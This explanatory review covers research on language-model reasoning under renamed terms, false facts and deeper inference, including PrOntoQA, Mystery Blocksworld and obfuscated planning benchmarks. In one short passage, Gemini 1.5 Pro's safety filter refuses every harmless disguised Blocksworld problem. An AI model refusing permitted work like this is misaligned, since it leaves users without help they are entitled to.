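# How language models reason when names, facts and inference depth change

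## What a logical reasoning test measures and what a variant changes

Logical reasoning benchmarks are collections of short problems that measure how well an AI system works out what follows from a set of statements. Most systems tested today are large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They answer questions by predicting one token after another. A model's benchmark score is the share of problems it answers correctly, which doesn't show how it reached those answers. The model may have applied rules of inference to the given statements, recalled a fact or an answer from its training text, or used a regularity in how the problems were built. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers change the problems in controlled ways and compare the model's answers before and after.

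### The parts of a problem

The statements that a problem supplies are its premises, and the statement to judge is the query. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduce PrOntoQA, a benchmark of machine-generated proofs, with an example that reduces to three premises:

- Fae is a cat.
- Every cat is a carnivore.
- No carnivore is herbivorous.

The query is "Fae is not herbivorous", and the correct answer is True. Premises entail a query if the query is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Many benchmarks, including those used in *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), allow three answers: True if the premises entail the query, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown if they do neither. The premises don't have to be true in the real world, but they must not contradict one another.

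The proof for Fae uses one rule of deduction, modus ponens, twice. From "every f is a g" and "a is an f", the rule yields "a is a g". Applied to the cat premise, it gives "Fae is a carnivore", and applied again, it gives "Fae is not herbivorous". Each application is a hop, and a conclusion's depth is the number of inference steps it needs, here two. The general statements form an ontology, a set of concepts with subtype relations and properties. Saparov and He's full version has a larger ontology, in which carnivores are also mammals and mammals are vertebrates. For this query, those extra statements are distractors, which are related to the problem but don't affect the answer. They can still mislead a model, because "Fae is a mammal" is a valid step that leads away from the goal.

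A model may write out such steps before it answers, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. Reasoning models are models trained to write long chains of thought. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing out steps matters because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, while a proof may need any number of steps.

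### Where a right answer can come from

Someone who had read only the first premise could answer the Fae problem correctly, since cats do not live on plants. A model could do the same, or it could have seen the problem before. Memorisation means answering from stored problems or answers instead of from the premises given. Nwadike and colleagues define it more strictly, as the near-exact reproduction of an earlier text. This typically works only when the wording barely changes, so altered problems are useful for detecting it.

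Contamination is the presence of test problems or close copies in the training data, where a model can memorise them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the publicly released training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. (Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.) The researchers also looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. On two programming benchmarks, none of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

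A test is in-distribution if its problems come from the same source as the training data or the examples in the prompt, and out-of-distribution if they differ in some stated way. For example, if the prompt contains worked two-hop problems about animals, another two-hop problem about animals is in-distribution, while a five-hop one is out-of-distribution in depth. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a 2022 review of the field, notes that in-distribution success has often been a poor guide to more complex kinds of generalisation. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of test they are running when a model's training data are secret.

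Stored answers cannot explain everything that current models do. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm that *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) uses to refute two long-standing hypotheses about how much time two basic computing problems require. Whether a model keeps its answer to an easy problem when the names or wording change is a separate question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), similarly distinguishes failing a task outright from performing adequately until a minor change to the task makes the results worse.

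### Five alterations of one problem

In what follows, the original is the problem as published and a variant is the same problem after a controlled alteration.

The first variant uses new names: Tam is a blick, every blick is a dorple, and no dorple is sorful. It follows by the same two hops as before that Tam is not sorful, but knowledge about cats doesn't help. Renaming has to be one-to-one and cover every occurrence of a name. If "carnivore" became "dorple" in one premise but not in the other, the chain would break. Researchers call renaming obfuscation when it removes meaning altogether, for example by replacing words with random strings.

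False facts can enter a problem in two ways. One is to rename the terms of the original again, this time with familiar words, as in "Every cat is a daffodil, no daffodil is furry, Fae is a cat". These premises entail that Fae is not furry, so the answer is still True. The other is to change a premise in place. If the third premise becomes "every carnivore is herbivorous", the original query is now False, and the test's makers have to recompute the answer. The daffodil version is better for studying the content effect, which is the influence of a statement's believability on a judgement of whether an argument is valid, because it changes the believability without changing the correct answer.

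Replacing "every cat is a carnivore" with "every cat is a felid" and "every felid is a carnivore" lengthens the chain to a depth of three without changing the answer. If the test makers instead extend the chain past its old conclusion and ask about the new one, such as whether Fae is warm-blooded, they also need a new answer. More premises do not guarantee more inference. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use ordering problems in which n people stand in a line, n − 1 premises each compare two neighbours, and the query concerns the people at the two ends. A full derivation goes through the whole line, but the person at the front appears in only one premise, and that premise settles the query whether n is 4 or 1,024. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut and therefore treat n as a measure of input size, not of inference.

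When the facts and rules change, the answer always has to be worked out again. For example, a new set might be "every carnivore is a cat", "no carnivore is herbivorous" and "Fae is a cat". It has the same vocabulary and number of rules as the original, but nothing now makes Fae a carnivore, so the answer is Unknown. This kind of resampling targets statistical features, which are countable properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. If most problems with many rules happen to be True, a model can score well by responding to the number of rules. A new sample without that correlation removes the advantage.

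The last kind of change is equivalent rewording. "Anything that is not a carnivore is not a cat" is the contrapositive of the second premise and is true in exactly the same situations, so using it instead cannot change the answer. Replacing a word with a synonym is less safe. Zhou and colleagues give the premise "My car has four wheels", which implies that the speaker owns a car. If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, that conclusion no longer follows. They therefore apply laws of logic to a symbolic version of each problem and have a language model translate the result back into English. Of 360 cases in which a tested model contradicted itself across two versions, they traced four to a faulty translation and one to a misread output. Another model screened the cases first and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so a few more faults may have been missed.

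### The invariance condition

The renaming case has a compact mathematical statement. Let x be a problem, π a renaming and f the function from problems to the model's answers. A model that uses only logical form satisfies

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

Renaming the problem and then answering it gives the same result as answering it and then renaming the answer. If the query were "What is Fae?" and the answer "a carnivore", the answer to the renamed problem should be "a dorple". π leaves a label such as True unchanged, so the condition reduces to f(π(x)) = f(x).

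Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, prove this property for a network that they designed to have it. They divide the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which π may permute, and tokens with a fixed meaning, which π must leave unchanged. In the Fae problem, "every" and "no" belong to the fixed group, and swapping them would produce a different problem. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, an earlier paper from 2018, observes that a model should ideally treat "p and q entails q" and "a and b entails b" as identical, and describes training on randomly renamed copies to encourage this.

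Since the condition is all-or-nothing, Işık and Li also report a graded measure. They give the model n renamed copies of one problem, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the distinct answers, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if no two do. It suits tasks with long answers. It overstates consistency on True-or-False questions, where a model that answered True to five of ten copies and False to the other five would still score 0.89.

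The condition holds only when the meanings of the names are not themselves premises. Without the premise "no carnivore is herbivorous", many readers of the original will still answer True, because they take "carnivore" to rule out living on plants. By form alone the answer is Unknown, and the same readers will say so once "carnivore" becomes "dorple". Their answer changes without any mistake in reasoning, because the renaming removes a premise they had been supplying themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a similar example, in which Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son and therefore Greg's cousin. Philosophers call this a material consequence, since it depends on what "mother", "brother" and "cousin" mean, and contrast it with a formal consequence, which depends on structure alone.

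A benchmark's premises must therefore state everything the proof needs. Otherwise, part of any drop in performance after renaming comes from missing information. Numbers need similar care because arithmetic relations hold between them. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names and figures in Wikipedia passages and attaches rules to each passage, for instance that the injured and the dead must still add up to the total number of casualties.

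### Why a score falls

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 75 of the 100 variants. The drop has at least four possible explanations, and they can all be true at once.

The model may have stored the answers to the originals. If so, where the correct answer has changed, the model's errors should tend to repeat the old one. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on nine models. All nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers change with the names, losing up to 15.7 percentage points on a single type of question, but their wrong answers rarely matched the answer from the original passage.

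That result better fits a second explanation, that models rely on world knowledge. Familiar people, places and dates may make a passage easier to reason about even for a model that has no answer to recall. The evidence is mixed. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that admit exceptions, compared invented words with real names across seven models and found no reliable change in accuracy when the structure stayed constant, although all seven did better with real names on one type of problem. Overall accuracy can also stay similar when results on individual problems change, because gains and losses can cancel. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on Jiang and Zhai's original ordering problems and 72.0% on reworded versions, but in 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two right.

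The variant may simply be harder than the original. Contrapositives add negations, and invented words often break into more tokens. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out for equivalent rewordings. They compared two sets of rewritten problems of similar complexity and found that OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of them and from wrong to right on 10.8%. They argue that if difficulty were causing the changes, right-to-wrong changes would have far outnumbered the reverse. This argument works for the comparison between the rewritten sets but is weaker for the drop in accuracy from the original problems, which reached 20 points. Accuracy drops only when more answers go from right to wrong than the reverse, so added difficulty may well explain some of that drop.

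Results can also differ by chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and a small test set adds noise, so careful studies test for statistical significance. When Liu and colleagues ran the same original problems repeatedly, Qwen3-Next-80B gave inconsistent results on 2.6% of them, compared with 19.2% between the two rewritten sets. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, though they measured the 2.6% on the easier originals, and a model's results may vary more on harder problems.

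### Why a pass is limited evidence

A model that answers True to everything satisfies the invariance condition. Less extreme cases are common. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 with a chain of thought gave consistent but wrong answers to both versions of a problem in 16.4% of pairs. Scoring a pair as passed only if both answers are correct fixes this problem, but a model that guesses at random between True and False still passes a quarter of the time.

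Training can also prepare a model for unpublished variants. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the unseen half. Across the benchmarks they tried, such gains mostly did not extend to related tests. New problems from a familiar generator are therefore a weaker check than they appear. A renamed copy of a leaked problem is weaker still, because Spiesberger and colleagues would count the leaked original as a semantic duplicate of it.

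Any experiment covers a finite range of cases. Jiang and Zhai therefore treat success on a test as support only for the cases tried, although a test can expose a failure. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99.9% of their original ordering problems and 99.4% of the reworded ones for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it correctly answered 94.0% of the originals but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. The longer set also presented its problems differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

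## The same proofs over fictional, true and false ontologies

PrOntoQA, the benchmark that the Fae problem comes from, tests how invented names and false facts affect deduction. Saparov and He generate its problems with a program, which lets them change the concepts while keeping the form of the proofs the same. The fictional ontologies use invented words such as "wumpus", the true ones use real words in true statements, and the false ones arrange real words at random, which usually produces falsehoods such as "all mammals are cats". They ran the main experiments in September 2022 and published the study in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

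### Building a problem in four steps

The program first generates an ontology, which is a single chain of three to ten concepts where each is a subtype of the next. Any concept may also have a property. In the Fae problem, the chain runs from cats up to animals, and carnivores have the property "not herbivorous".

Next, the program generates a proof by moving up the chain. It picks a random starting concept, assigns an individual to it ("Fae is a cat") and applies modus ponens once per step. It stops at a concept or a property when the proof has the required number of hops.

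The third step translates the ontology into the context, the paragraph of premises given to the model. A simple grammar turns the link between cats and carnivores into "All cats are carnivores" or "Every cat is a carnivore". The context covers the whole ontology, including the parts that the proof doesn't use.

Finally, the program translates the proof into a query, a reference chain of thought and a label. Half the time, the query is the proof's conclusion and the label is True. Otherwise, the query is the negation of the conclusion and the label is False. Each step of the proof becomes a sentence in the chain of thought. The grammar is simple enough for a parser to recover the logic from sentences that a model writes.

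Saparov and He drew every problem independently, so the fictional problems aren't paired with true versions of the same problems. They compared average accuracy across sets of problems, which doesn't directly test the invariance condition.

### Why the problems need a distractor

In problems built this way, each property appears in exactly one sentence of the context. This is a flaw because a model can judge a query such as "Fae is not herbivorous" by finding the sentence containing "herbivorous" and checking whether it also contains "not", ignoring which concept the sentence describes. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, predicted the label almost perfectly on such problems.

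They therefore add a distractor to every problem. The program adds a new concept with no connection to the ontology, gives it the opposite property and inserts the resulting sentence at a random position. In the Fae problem, the distractor could be "every insect is herbivorous". The context now mentions both "herbivorous" and "not herbivorous", and the model has to work out which applies to Fae.

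A model could still choose the right sentence by counting mentions, without following the chain, because the distractor's concept appears in no other sentence, while the relevant concept usually appears in several. In one problem from Saparov and He, the distractor's "yumpus" occurs once and the relevant "dumpus" three times. InstructGPT's poor results on long proofs suggest that it didn't rely on counting, but a high score on labels alone cannot rule this out for a stronger model.

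### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Since a model can reach the right label through faulty reasoning, Saparov and He also grade its chain of thought. Their program parses each sentence into a logical formula, checks whether the formula follows from the context and the earlier sentences, and classifies it in three respects.

Each step is classified by validity, atomicity and utility. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules in the reference proofs, which here means modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule, such as one that combines two general statements into a third, and invalid otherwise. A step is atomic if it uses a rule exactly once, and non-atomic if it skips something. For utility, a step is misleading if its premises belong to the reference proof but its conclusion doesn't. A canonical step is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading.

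| Kind of step | Example, where the goal is "Fae is not herbivorous" |
|---|---|
| Canonical | From "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" |
| Misleading | From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" |
| Non-atomic | From "Fae is a cat" directly to "Fae is not herbivorous" |
| Broadly valid | From two general premises to "No cat is herbivorous" |
| Invalid | From "Cats are carnivores" to "Every carnivore is a cat" |

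A proof is correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Steps off the path don't affect this, even if they are invalid. Under strict proof accuracy, every step on the path must be canonical. The relaxed measures also allow skipped steps, broadly valid steps or both, and the most permissive is valid proof accuracy.

Across all their experiments, Saparov and He found that label accuracy correlated poorly with strict proof accuracy and best with valid proof accuracy, the permissive measure. They conclude that labels are a fair guide to reasoning and that valid proof accuracy is the most suitable measure. The first conclusion has good support, because a model that guessed would get about half the labels right but produce hardly any connected proofs. The second is weaker because it assumes that labels reflect reasoning.

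### How InstructGPT performed

Each prompt contained eight worked problems followed by one test problem. Proofs had one, three or five hops. The context listed its sentences either in the order the proof uses them (bottom-up) or in reverse (top-down). With three types of ontology, this makes 18 settings for text-davinci-002, the strongest version of InstructGPT. Experiments on five other GPT-3 models brought the total to 48 settings of 400 problems each. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

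Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. Its accuracy was slightly lower on false ontologies than on fictional ones, and much higher on true ones, where it didn't drop when the proofs grew from three hops to five. When the model couldn't rely on true facts, it handled one and three hops well, but Saparov and He report that its accuracy fell to chance on five-hop problems in top-down order.

For five-hop, top-down problems about fictional concepts, valid proof accuracy was 54.5%. Guessing would get about half the labels right, but it wouldn't produce a connected five-step proof, so the model was still deriving the conclusion in about half the cases.

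In five-hop proofs about fictional concepts, about 93% of steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. To find where proofs went wrong, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof. Most often it was a misleading step that was otherwise valid and atomic. In smaller models, it was more often an invalid or skipped step.

One printed example shows how this happens. Alex is a zumpus, and the query is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly derived that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The premise "every dumpus is not hot" would then have answered the query. Instead, the model continued to vumpus and numpus, where the ontology ends. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, which returned it to the bottom of the chain. It finished with "Alex is feisty" and the label True, although the correct label was False.

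Saparov and He describe this as a failure of proof planning, meaning that the model doesn't systematically explore its options when several valid steps are available. The longer it spent off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. They tried two remedies on 100 five-hop problems. Sampling 40 proofs per problem and selecting the one with the most total probability gave 56% accuracy. Adding wrong turns followed by backtracking to the worked examples gave 55%. Neither result differs significantly from 54.5%. In the individual failures they inspected, the model had assigned a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so drawing more samples would not have helped.

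These problems require little planning, however, because each concept in a single chain leads only to its own property and the next concept up. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) measures the planning a problem requires by its lookahead, the minimum number of rounds of breadth-first search (trying all one-step continuations, then all two-step ones, and so on) needed to reveal the correct next step. When Alex had become a dumpus, one round was enough, because one of the available steps answered the query. InstructGPT's failure to stop at the right place is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a fork whose branches look alike for many steps. Huang and colleagues generated problems with such forks, also using invented words, and trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B to name the next step without writing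 out its reasoning. It reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads of up to 256 when they raised the difficulty gradually, compared with 45% when they mixed all difficulties from the start.

### Why true ontologies were easier

If each step of a proof succeeds independently with probability q, a proof of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. When q is 0.9, the model completes 73% of three-step proofs and 59% of five-step proofs. InstructGPT's accuracy on true ontologies showed no such decline, so the model probably wasn't depending on five fallible steps in a row. Saparov and He infer that it used knowledge from its training to skip hops. For example, a model that has learned that cats are vertebrates doesn't have to infer first that they are carnivores and then that they are mammals.

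Models did no better with false ontologies than with fictional ones, even though false ontologies use familiar words and fictional ones use invented words. Familiar words alone therefore can't explain why models do better with true ontologies. The cause must be the truth of the statements or something that accompanies it.

The model may instead have recalled the answer and written a proof to match, or taken every step and used its knowledge only to choose which one came next. Picking the wrong step when several were available was the main source of error, so better choices could have raised accuracy as much as skipping steps would.

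The true ontologies also varied less, because the researchers drew them from three they had written by hand but generated the fictional and false ones afresh. If each draw was uniform, the chance that at least one of the eight worked examples used the same ontology as the test problem was 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. The model could then have copied parts of a proof from its prompt. A fairer comparison would use a new true ontology for every example, or repeat the false ones as often as the true ones.

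The similar results for fictional and false ontologies are also only limited evidence that false premises do no harm. In a random ontology, a model's beliefs about the query will agree with the correct label in some problems and conflict with it in others. Belief can then help in some problems and hurt in others, and averaging the results can hide both effects. Experiments on belief need problems designed so that the model's beliefs conflict with the correct label.

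### Scores of newer models

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tested four newer models, all from 2025, on 500 of the benchmark's five-hop problems about fictional concepts. The prompt only told the models to reason step by step and gave no worked examples. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Reasoner all scored 100% in each of three runs.

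Smaller models came close. GPT-5-nano scored 99.6%, Gemma3-27B 98.8% and Qwen3-32B 95.6%, or 2, 6 and 22 errors in 500 problems. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often produced gibberish rather than a flawed proof. When Wang and colleagues had models translate the problems into formal logic for a separate program to solve, GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell to 59.0%. A model can therefore reason well in English about premises it cannot reliably formalise.

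*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which introduces a newer set of proof tasks, calls a benchmark obsolete once it can no longer distinguish between levels of ability. By that standard, five-hop PrOntoQA is obsolete for leading models, though it still separates some small ones.

The 54.5% and 100% scores aren't directly comparable. One of the problems that Wang and colleagues print is the Alex problem, with the same concepts and properties but with its sentences in the easier bottom-up order. That problem has been public since the original study, so the models may have seen it in training. Wang and colleagues graded only the labels, so the models could also have used the mention-counting cue. Even so, contamination or cues would have to produce the right label every time to explain perfect scores from four models, and competent deduction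 more likely explains most of the result.

Models that score perfectly on fictional ontologies also can't score higher on true ones. Any benefit they still get from world knowledge would have to appear elsewhere, such as in longer proofs, where Wang and colleagues found that accuracy still declines. They didn't test true or false ontologies, so their results don't show whether false premises cause errors in newer models.

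Later versions of PrOntoQA add deduction rules other than modus ponens. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on an extension with six deduction rules. Success on proof by cases improved markedly between 0.77 and 1.1 billion parameters, and success on proof by contradiction did so between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the only cause.

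### Finding the missing premise

A fictional ontology can also test reasoning other than deduction. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, remove statements from an ontology and have a model propose what is missing. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, contains more than 2,000 problems that require induction (inferring a general rule from particular cases) and abduction (inferring a hypothesis that would explain some observations). All the concepts are fictional, so a model can't recall the missing statements from memory. For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't measure how much real knowledge would help.

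The program builds a tree of concepts one to four levels high, hides some of the tree's statements and adds observations that the hidden statements would explain. In one problem, gergits are rainy and are a kind of dalpist, and dalpists are liquid and brown. The observations are that Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown, and the hidden statement is "Pamela is a gergit". A model could also answer that Pamela is a dalpist and that Pamela is rainy, which explains the same observations but uses two hypotheses instead of one.

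Sun and Saparov score the two answers differently. Weak accuracy accepts any set of hypotheses that explains all the observations. Strong accuracy requires an exact match with the hidden statements, which form the simplest explanation. A third measure, quality, gives partial credit. Let n(h) be the number of times that hypothesis h serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. For a proposed set H and the hidden set H*,

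q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) / (average of n(h) over H*),

and q(H) is zero if H leaves any observation unexplained. "Pamela is a gergit" serves in three proofs, so its average is 3. In the longer answer, "Pamela is a dalpist" serves in two and "Pamela is rainy" in one, for an average of 1.5 and a quality of 0.5. To check the measure, the researchers had three people choose the best of three hypotheses in each of 100 problems. It agreed with the majority 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length.

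With one hidden statement and a tree of height one, the models generally scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Problems with several hidden statements were much harder. Accuracy on these fell from above 80% at height one to below 50% at height two for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden statements only rose from 3.0 to 3.5. The number of visible statements also rose, from 9 to 14, and Sun and Saparov attribute the drop to having several hypotheses and a more complex tree together. At height four, with about 47 visible statements, all these models still reached at least 20% weak accuracy, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

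The most common error at every height was an unnecessary hypothesis. For example, one model correctly inferred that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already followed because the premises made dropants a kind of gomper. Other answers reversed a rule, repeated an observation as its own explanation or mentioned things that weren't in the problem. Under strong accuracy, one redundant hypothesis makes the whole answer count as wrong.

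Reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not close it. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B, an older open model. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Eight worked examples improved strong accuracy and quality at heights three and four when the example trees were the same height as the test trees, but made no significant difference when the example trees had height one.

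## Replacing every name in a planning problem or a set of documents

Fictional ontologies change only the concept names and leave the rest in ordinary English. In planning problems, researchers can also rename the actions and relations, so that no familiar word suggests how the situation works. A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and its solution is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Programs called planners search through the possible actions to find a solution. They treat names as arbitrary labels, so renaming doesn't affect them. Language models may depend on the names, and comparing their scores before and after renaming gives a first estimate of how much.

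### Blocksworld in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic planning domain, a set of actions and relations that can generate many problems. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. It can lift a block only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If a blue block is on an orange one and the goal is the reverse, a correct plan is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one.

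A program called a validator checks a plan by carrying out its steps. It rejects the plan if a precondition is false at any step or if the goal is false at the end. Any plan that works is correct, but, as with proofs, a guess almost never works.

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics. They suspected that names such as "pick up" let a model draw on everyday knowledge instead of the stated rules, so they also made versions with the names disguised. One, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with misleading words, and another replaces them with random strings. The table shows one action in all three versions, with the random strings cut to four characters.

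| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block A | Attack object A | u64y A |
| Preconditions | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, Planet A, Harmony | tv30 A, af9t A, cql4 |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain A | a46z A |
| Becomes false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

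Random strings only remove the meaning of the names, while misleading words add a meaning unrelated to the rules. Knowing about attacks and pain doesn't help a reader solve the problem and may get in the way. The words can even set off a safety filter. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any Mystery Blocksworld problems, and the filter's report rated the probability of dangerous content as medium.

### GPT-4 and the case for pattern matching

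Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34.3%) in their original wording, 26 (4.3%) when misleading words replaced the names and 12 (2%) when random strings replaced them. Without the example, it solved 210, 1 and 0, respectively.

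These English prompts differ in wording as well as names. The plain version explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the disguised versions list each action's preconditions and effects. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the problems in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, where renaming changes only the names. GPT-4 scored lower on the plain problems in PDDL than in English, but its score still fell from 75 to 17 when the names were misleading. The wording of the English prompts therefore can't be the main cause of the drop.

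Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models seemed to rely mainly on pattern matching and not on an internal model of the problem built from the prompt. On this view, a model continues a plan with whatever actions usually come next in text about stacking blocks, and it has little basis for choosing actions when the words are unfamiliar. They based this conclusion partly on an experiment in which they retested InstructGPT on problems it had solved, using a different worked example, and found that accuracy dropped. This is weak evidence, because the model had already got all of these problems right, so changing the prompt could lower the score but not raise it.

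Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran a more convincing test in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* They added a dictionary to the Mystery Blocksworld prompt, explaining, for instance, that "Harmony" means the hand is empty, and invited the model to plan in ordinary terms and then translate the plan back. GPT-4 translates well and could solve a third of the plain problems, so it should have recovered most of its lost accuracy if it could combine the two skills, but it reached only 10%.

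Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, describe a model that tended to ignore the disguised vocabulary in its prompt and write ordinary Blocksworld actions. This is direct evidence of a model falling back on familiar plans. We would expect such errors from memorisation, since the answer fits the original problem rather than the variant.

One of the 2023 results fits the pattern-matching account less well. When the worked example also tracked the state of the blocks after every action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the problems with misleading words instead of 26. The same prompt made almost no difference on plain problems (214 instead of 206). GPT-4 may therefore have failed some of the disguised problems because it wrote the plan without intermediate steps for tracking unfamiliar facts.

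### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings, without a worked example. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, solving 62.6%, but it solved 0.8% of those with misleading words under the same conditions.

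The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% could reflect the unseen names, the use of random strings or a change in the prompt format. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so o1-preview could have seen its vocabulary in training. The researchers generated new random strings to guard against that, but they also changed the format of the prompt. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), reports that random names also lowered o1-preview's score in the Logistics domain, from 94% to 52%. The smaller o1-mini scored 56.6% on plain Blocksworld, 19.1% with misleading words and 3.5% with random strings.

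Some of o1-preview's failures were false claims that a problem had no solution, rather than faulty plans. In a run with random strings as names and one worked example, it declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, an error it never made on plain Blocksworld.

### A harder test with 360 new tasks

Five-block problems no longer separate the strongest models on the plain version. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which now includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps.

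Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the task, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked its plan. The researchers then replaced the name of every action, relation and object with a random string and ran all the tasks again.

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
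|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best of three conventional planners, given 30 minutes of computing time per task, solved 234 tasks whether the names were meaningful or random. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more with meaningful names and came within three tasks of that total with random ones.

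All six models solved fewer tasks after the renaming, but stronger models didn't always lose less. GPT-5 solved many more of the original tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its total fell by more than twice as large a percentage. Some of the smaller differences are probably chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 tasks in the Transport domain with the original names and 34 with random strings, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld.

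### Recognising a domain without its names

Replacing names with random strings leaves the structure of the rules intact, so someone who knows Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, could still recognise it from how its actions fit together. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the disguised tasks and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains this way. It could then have used strategies it had learned for those domains, so its score may overstate how well it works from unfamiliar rules.

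If recognition explained the high score, the model should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

| Domain | Recognised | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

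The totals fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 (6.7%) in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 (5.0%) in the others, so there is no sign that the result depended on recognition. The comparison is weakened, however, because the domains differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and because a model can recognise a domain without mentioning it. Unmentioned recognition is a more serious problem if the researchers saw only part of the reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's public interface provides summaries of Gemini's reasoning and not the full text.

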